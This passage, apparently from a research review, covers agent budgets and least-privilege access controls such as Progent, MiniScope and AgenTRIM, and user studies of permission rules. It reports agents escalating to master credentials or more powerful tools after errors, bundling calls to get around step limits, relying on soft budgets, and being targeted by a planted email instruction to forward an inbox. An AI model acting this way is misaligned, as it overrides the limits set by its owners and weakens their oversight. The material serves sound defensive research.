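| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

With a cap of 50, agents made almost the same number of calls with or without the tracker but solved many more tasks with it. Agents with the tracker probably planned their work to finish before the program cut them off. The tracker also includes advice on how to behave when the budget is large or small, so the experiment doesn't show how much the budget numbers alone would help.

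Using leftover budget can also improve accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues built a system that checks its answer and, if calls remain, starts a new attempt. It answered 24.6% of the web questions correctly, compared with 18.7% when it stopped at the first answer that passed its check.

Staying within a budget doesn't prove that an agent is taking the budget into account. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) makes this distinction after finding that agents responded weakly, and sometimes in the wrong direction, when the stated budget changed. With a looser budget, a Gemini model spent more on questions it could have answered for less.

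Lamb and colleagues found that an outcome reward does not teach agents to adapt to a budget. Their prompts stated the total and remaining budget at every turn. Before training, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps and the smaller one 19%. Training on task success alone raised these rates, but the agent took about the same number of steps whatever budget the prompt stated.

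Agents trained with penalties for overspending generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger and the task harder. They also completed more tasks within budget, including at budgets they had not seen in training. When limited to ten steps, several of these agents made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with about one for the agent trained on success alone. The prompt encouraged them to bundle calls in this way. Bundling can get around a limit on steps, just as it can get around a charge per call. No method kept every run within budget, so Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

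An agent also needs to know how much more of its budget a task will use. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five leading models working on four kinds of task. They then replayed each run and asked the same model at every turn either to estimate how much more of the budget the task would use or to declare the task impossible. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated, on every kind of task. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

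### Budgets that always stretch

This optimism matters when an agent can ask for a larger budget. Suppose a task is worth $10, and the agent has spent its budget of $4 and estimates that another $2 will finish the job. The first $4 is gone either way, so the owner should agree if the extra $2 buys more than a 20% chance of success. If the agent's estimates keep being too low, it makes the same request at $6, $8 and $10. Each extension can look sensible by itself, even though the last one brings the total to $12, more than the task is worth.

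The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this kind of limit a soft budget constraint when describing socialist economies, where state-owned companies that lost money never had to close. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that these companies demanded more and more resources and barely responded to prices, which led to general shortages. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003), Kornai, Maskin and Roland compare the soft budget constraint with other commitment problems, in which someone would benefit from being able to rule out a later decision in advance.

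An agent could learn to rely on a soft budget during training. If the program always grants an extension, running out never lowers the reward, so the agent has no reason to stay within the stated limit. Many such agents sharing a set of processors could produce shortages like those Kornai described.

Refusing every extension also has a drawback. *Robust Capital Budgeting* (2026) cites evidence that company managers who exhaust their budgets stop spending until the next reset, whatever opportunities arise. It still finds that a spending limit minimizes worst-case regret when managers know more than headquarters and benefit personally from spending. The more they benefit, the lower the limit should be. An agent trained on outcomes is in a similar position to these managers. Its owner could set aside a second fixed sum for extensions and grant them for demonstrated progress instead of relying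 on the agent's forecast.

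## Least-privilege access

An agent should have only the access its task requires. This follows the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out for programs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) applies the rule to agents together with complete mediation, under which the system checks a program's authority each time the program uses it.

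Least privilege suits administrator accounts and private files because it doesn't require setting a penalty for their use, which is hard when accidents are rare. To withhold an account, someone only has to know that the task doesn't need it. The agent then can't overuse the account, whatever reward it was trained on. Noyan similarly argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however sophisticated its reasoning.

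Few organizations achieve least-privilege access even for ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of cloud systems in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Excess permissions persist because most holders never use them. Agents may be more likely to use them, since many of the models Yang and colleagues tested switched to a more powerful tool after an error.

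### Checking every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the instructions in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy, which is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
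2. The agent searches for the email. The program compares the call with the rules and lets it through. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and no language model takes part in this check.
3. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read email, look up the Slack account and post there.
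4. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, tests whether the new policy would permit any call that the old one did not. It would, so the change needs approval.
5. The agent learns the user's Slack name. The model proposes to allow posts to that name only. This removes permissions without adding any, so it takes effect automatically.
6. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email. The program blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

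If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect without approval only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only shrink, even if a planted instruction fools the model that writes the policy.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which the data contain planted instructions. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second test, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, again with little effect on task completion.

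The solver's guarantee contributed nothing to these results, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user. The protection came from the model that wrote the policies. Its first policy, without any updates, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Expansions made up 6% of the updates, so the later reviews would have taken little work.

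Both tests measure resistance to attackers. Progent would apply the same rules to an agent that overreached on its own initiative, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would block such an agent's actions. They also exclude attacks that stay within the access a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one permitted product over another.

### Deriving permissions and hiding tools

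Progent uses a language model to decide what a task needs. MiniScope (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates this from permission categories that online services already publish. These categories, called scopes, are part of OAuth, the standard that lets one application use another without knowing the user's password. Each scope allows a set of operations, such as reading calendar events.

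Overlapping scopes make the calculation harder. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations fall under more than one scope. Suppose a task needs two operations. The narrowest scope for one allows three operations, and the narrowest for the other allows four different ones, so together they allow seven. A third scope that covers both needed operations might allow only five, but choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately would miss it.

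MiniScope instead chooses all the scopes together. Let $x_v$ be 1 if it selects scope $v$ and 0 if not, and let $S_i$ be the scopes that allow planned call $i$. It solves

$$\min \sum_v \text{cost}(v)\,x_v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v \in S_i} x_v \ge 1 \text{ for every call } i,$$

where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. MiniScope then asks the user to grant the selected scopes once, for the session or permanently. It checks each call against the grants and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

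This added 1% to 6% to the running time. Leading commercial models that did the same job found the smallest permissions in 70% to 83% of cases, and open models did so in 20% to 34%. Zhu and colleagues also used the method to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six with more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, advertised read-only functions but requested permissions that included deleting email. Those permissions covered 50 operations, though 32 would have been enough.

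Zhu and colleagues did not measure how many attacks MiniScope stops or how many tasks agents complete with it. MiniScope's protection is also coarser than Progent's. Permission to send a Slack message usually lets an agent message anyone in the workspace, whereas a Progent rule can limit the agent to specific recipients.

A third system, *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), controls which tools the agent can use at each step. It first runs the agent in a controlled environment to find out which tools the agent has and what they do. By default, it labels read-only tools as low-risk and tools that make lasting changes as high-risk. If the agent proposes only low-risk calls, it keeps access to every low-risk tool. If it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just those tools, and a second language model judges each call. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls wait for a later step.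 The judge receives a summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't argue for approval.

On AgentDojo, AgenTRIM allowed fewer successful attacks than any of the benchmark's own defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did with no defence. Agents used about a quarter of the tools available to them, but all of the available high-risk tools. The high-risk result is almost guaranteed, because AgenTRIM makes a high-risk tool available only after the agent has proposed using it.

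Betser and colleagues also report that Progent clearly reduces task completion, but Shi and colleagues did not find this. The two results may describe different versions of Progent, because Betser's team took its figures for rival systems from published papers and Progent has since been revised.

AgenTRIM's default labels offer little protection against needless reading. If an agent looks through staff files to answer a question about a musician, every step counts as low-risk because the agent changes nothing. Shi and colleagues likewise allowed all non-sensitive reading tools in their AgentDojo tests. A developer can label private files as high-risk, but someone first has to decide which files are private.

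### The choice that enforcement leaves open

A policy determines which tools an agent may use, but the agent still chooses among them. If the agent is authorised to use both the normal personnel system and the master credentials, enforcing the policy does not steer it towards the personnel system.

Parkinson and colleagues tested whether labels would help by adding a privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10 to the end of each tool's description. They labelled the normal personnel tool "write, cost 3" and the master credentials "administer, cost 9". The agent could ignore the labels. They also tried instructing the agent to use the fewest permissions necessary and, when a tool failed, to retry it or try others at the same level before moving to a more powerful one.

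The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the eight models, as percentages of all scenarios. "Early" and "late" escalation again mean before and after trying all three standard tools.

| Added information | Early | Late | Completed with standard tools only | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 4.0 |
| Labels | 19.1 | 53.9 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| Instruction | 9.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 | 7.0 |
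| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 36.4 | 51.1 | 9.6 |

Labels halved early escalation, but most of the drop became late escalation, in which the agent tried the other standard tools before using the powerful one. Three other models followed the same pattern. Kimi K2.5 responded better, and labels raised the share of scenarios it completed using only standard tools from 5.5% to 14.2%.

The content of the labels mattered. When the researchers added each tool's typical response time in the same format, early escalation did not fall significantly on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 it rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. In a smaller test on two models, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the benefit. Labels therefore don't have to be perfect, but agents also follow wrong ones, so a toolmaker could steer them towards a dangerous tool by labelling it as low-cost.

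The instruction told the agent to retry, and in these scenarios a second call to a standard tool always worked. Some of the instruction's benefit may come from revealing the solution rather than from making agents take privilege into account. Adding labels to the instruction did not always help. With labels, the share of scenarios that GPT-5.2 completed using only standard tools fell from 68.9% to 65.8%, and Claude's share fell from 30.0% to 20.0%. Even with both the instruction and labels, Qwen3.5-397B used a high-privilege tool in 39.3% of scenarios, so an owner who can't accept that rate has to remove the tool.

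### Requests that don't settle the boundary

Removing the right tools requires knowing what the user has authorised, which is often unclear from a request in plain language. In the Progent example, the user never mentioned Slack. What the user had authorised depended on the contents of an email, where an attacker could also put false instructions.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that limits an agent to the specific operations implied by the user's request. An OAuth scope might let an agent make bank transfers in general, whereas a request to pay this month's rent implies one transfer of a particular amount to a particular landlord. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, points out that dividing a task into operations can be ambiguous, and that a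 manipulated prompt could include more than the user intended.

Even a clear request may not have a single least-privileged solution, which is the subject of *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). Suppose an agent has to tell a team that a meeting has moved. It could do this with permission either to send email or to edit the team's calendar. Neither permission includes the other, and the agent needs at least one of them. Choosing between them requires judging whether a mistaken email is worse than a mistaken calendar entry, and least privilege was supposed to make such comparisons unnecessary.

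When neither option is clearly less powerful, MiniScope decides by counting operations, so reading a message counts the same as deleting one. Yang and colleagues left such cases out of their test, so its escalation rates are weak evidence of how agents choose in them.

### Rules that users write in advance

Users could also set the boundary themselves before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

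One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all the overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

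| Group | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model reviewed actions first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Wrote rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with model review, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

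Participants mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about overreach, they approved it 133 times out of 199. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and no useful ones, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know in advance what would come up that day, so leaving the decision until later was understandable.

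The reason they then approved so much is less clear. They agreed to 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked to approve every action. Selection could explain some of the difference, because the most cautious people had chosen "never" and saw no prompts. But it can't explain all of it, since 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead even counting the automatic refusals. The number of prompts can't explain it either, because this group saw fewer.

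Overreach in this study means going beyond the assigned task, which users sometimes welcome. Among the participants who reviewed each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Participants might have been stricter if their own money or messages had been at risk. The assignment to groups was also not fully random, because Yan added later recruits only to the rule-writing group, but the result was similar without them.

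### Setup, approval fatigue and blocked tasks

Least-privilege access takes work to set up before an agent starts running. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked the identities of a financial company's customers. The company first gave the agent's tools broad permissions because its access system could not tie a credential to a single agent's task. The agent had not abused these permissions, but they allowed it to do more than any one case required. Such excess access can breach financial regulations even without an attack.

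Software can do some of the setup. When Betser and colleagues tested their tool finder on 500 agent configurations, it missed only 0.3% of the tools. Zhu and colleagues extracted the permissions for ten applications from public documentation, including 247 operations and 84 scopes for Slack alone. But the documentation doesn't show which of those permissions a particular company should regard as dangerous.

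Asking users for permission reduces setup but gives them more to do during use. Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they start approving them without reading. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope's permissions fairly broad. They simulated three months of Gmail use by people with different habits and report that between 18% and 60% of requests needed confirmation. A simulated user who judged each request with security in mind saw a quarter as many prompts as under a system that asked about every operation separately.

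Fewer prompts can also mean weaker protection. A user who clicks "Always allow" every time sees a few prompts at the start and then none, because the agent already has every permission it tends to request. By then, the agent may have far more access than its current task needs. The session in Yan's experiment lasted about 11 minutes, which was too short to measure fatigue.

Access limits can also block legitimate tasks, and coarse limits are more likely to do so. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removes whole tools before the agent starts. The tool-removing defence blocked more legitimate work and let more attacks through than Progent did, because it can't allow a tool for one recipient and forbid it for another. In Yan's experiment, "never" rules blocked 11 actions that participants' tasks required. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore argues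 that researchers should report wrongly refused calls and the burden on users along with the attacks prevented.

An agent may treat a refusal as one more failed call and try a more powerful tool. Progent's default refusal message suggests that the agent "try other tools or arguments", which is safe only if Progent checks every tool call. In one of its two installation modes, Progent does not check the agent's built-in tools.

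Enforcement during training might reduce such attempts. If the training environment always blocks a powerful tool, the tool can't contribute to a successful rollout, and every attempt to use it wastes a step. An outcome reward would then tend to discourage the attempts. None of these three systems has been tested this way, and an agent might learn that the tool is blocked in training and try it again elsewhere.

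### When the task changes

Permissions that fit a task at the start may no longer fit as the task changes. Suppose an agent has to find out why a report is late and discovers that a database has stopped. Restarting the database would serve the original goal, but it is a different task with different risks. Soto (2026) argues in *When One Task Becomes Another* that the system around the agent should authorise it again each time the task changes in this way, because an agent intent on finishing may treat its goal as permission for any workaround.

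A permitted action can also give an agent new access. For example, an agent allowed to create accounts could create one that can spend money. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a separate authorization decision whenever a permitted call returns a resource that the agent's existing authority didn't cover. This addresses resource acquisition more directly than a list of allowed tools, because an agent may be able to acquire a new resource using only allowed tools.

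*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* would let an agent's authority change during a task, but make more consequential changes harder to obtain. OpenAI's guidance for companies similarly recommends stronger controls as the potential impact grows. *SafeHarness* (2026) issues a token for each tool that is valid only for a limited time and number of calls, so an agent loses access even if nobody revokes it.

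The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary. This avoids blocking tasks at the outset, but it has the same weakness as a soft budget. If the user approves most requests, as Yan's participants did, the initial limit delays the agent but does little to restrain it.

### Charging for access according to risk

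Before language models could use tools, security researchers had proposed a compromise between forbidding access and granting it freely. Parkinson and colleagues trace the idea to a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the United States government. The report proposed expressing risk in tokens. Later work suggested markets in which people could trade risk (Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi in 2008) and budgets for the roles that determine a person's access (Salim and colleagues in 2013). In these schemes, riskier access uses up more of a person's allowance, which gives people a reason to choose a less powerful option when it is enough.

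A daily allowance of risk would help agents most when no single set of permissions is clearly the smallest, or when an emergency justifies access that a fixed rule would forbid. An agent could then use the administrator's account to repair a failed server, but not for every routine update.

Penalizing an agent for failed tool calls would discourage the persistence that least privilege requires, as the costs in the labelling study illustrate. The three standard personnel tools had costs of 3, 4 and 3, and writing directly to the employee database had a cost of 8. If every attempt counted, trying each standard tool once would add up to a penalty of 10, so going straight to the database would incur a smaller one. If only successful calls counted, the penalty would be at most 4 for a standard tool and 8 for the database.

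People in these schemes save tokens because they want to use them later. An agent trained on outcomes has no such motive unless the charge is part of its reward or a program refuses further access once the allowance runs out. Parkinson and colleagues displayed the charges without deducting them, so their results don't show how agents would behave if taking risks used up their allowance.
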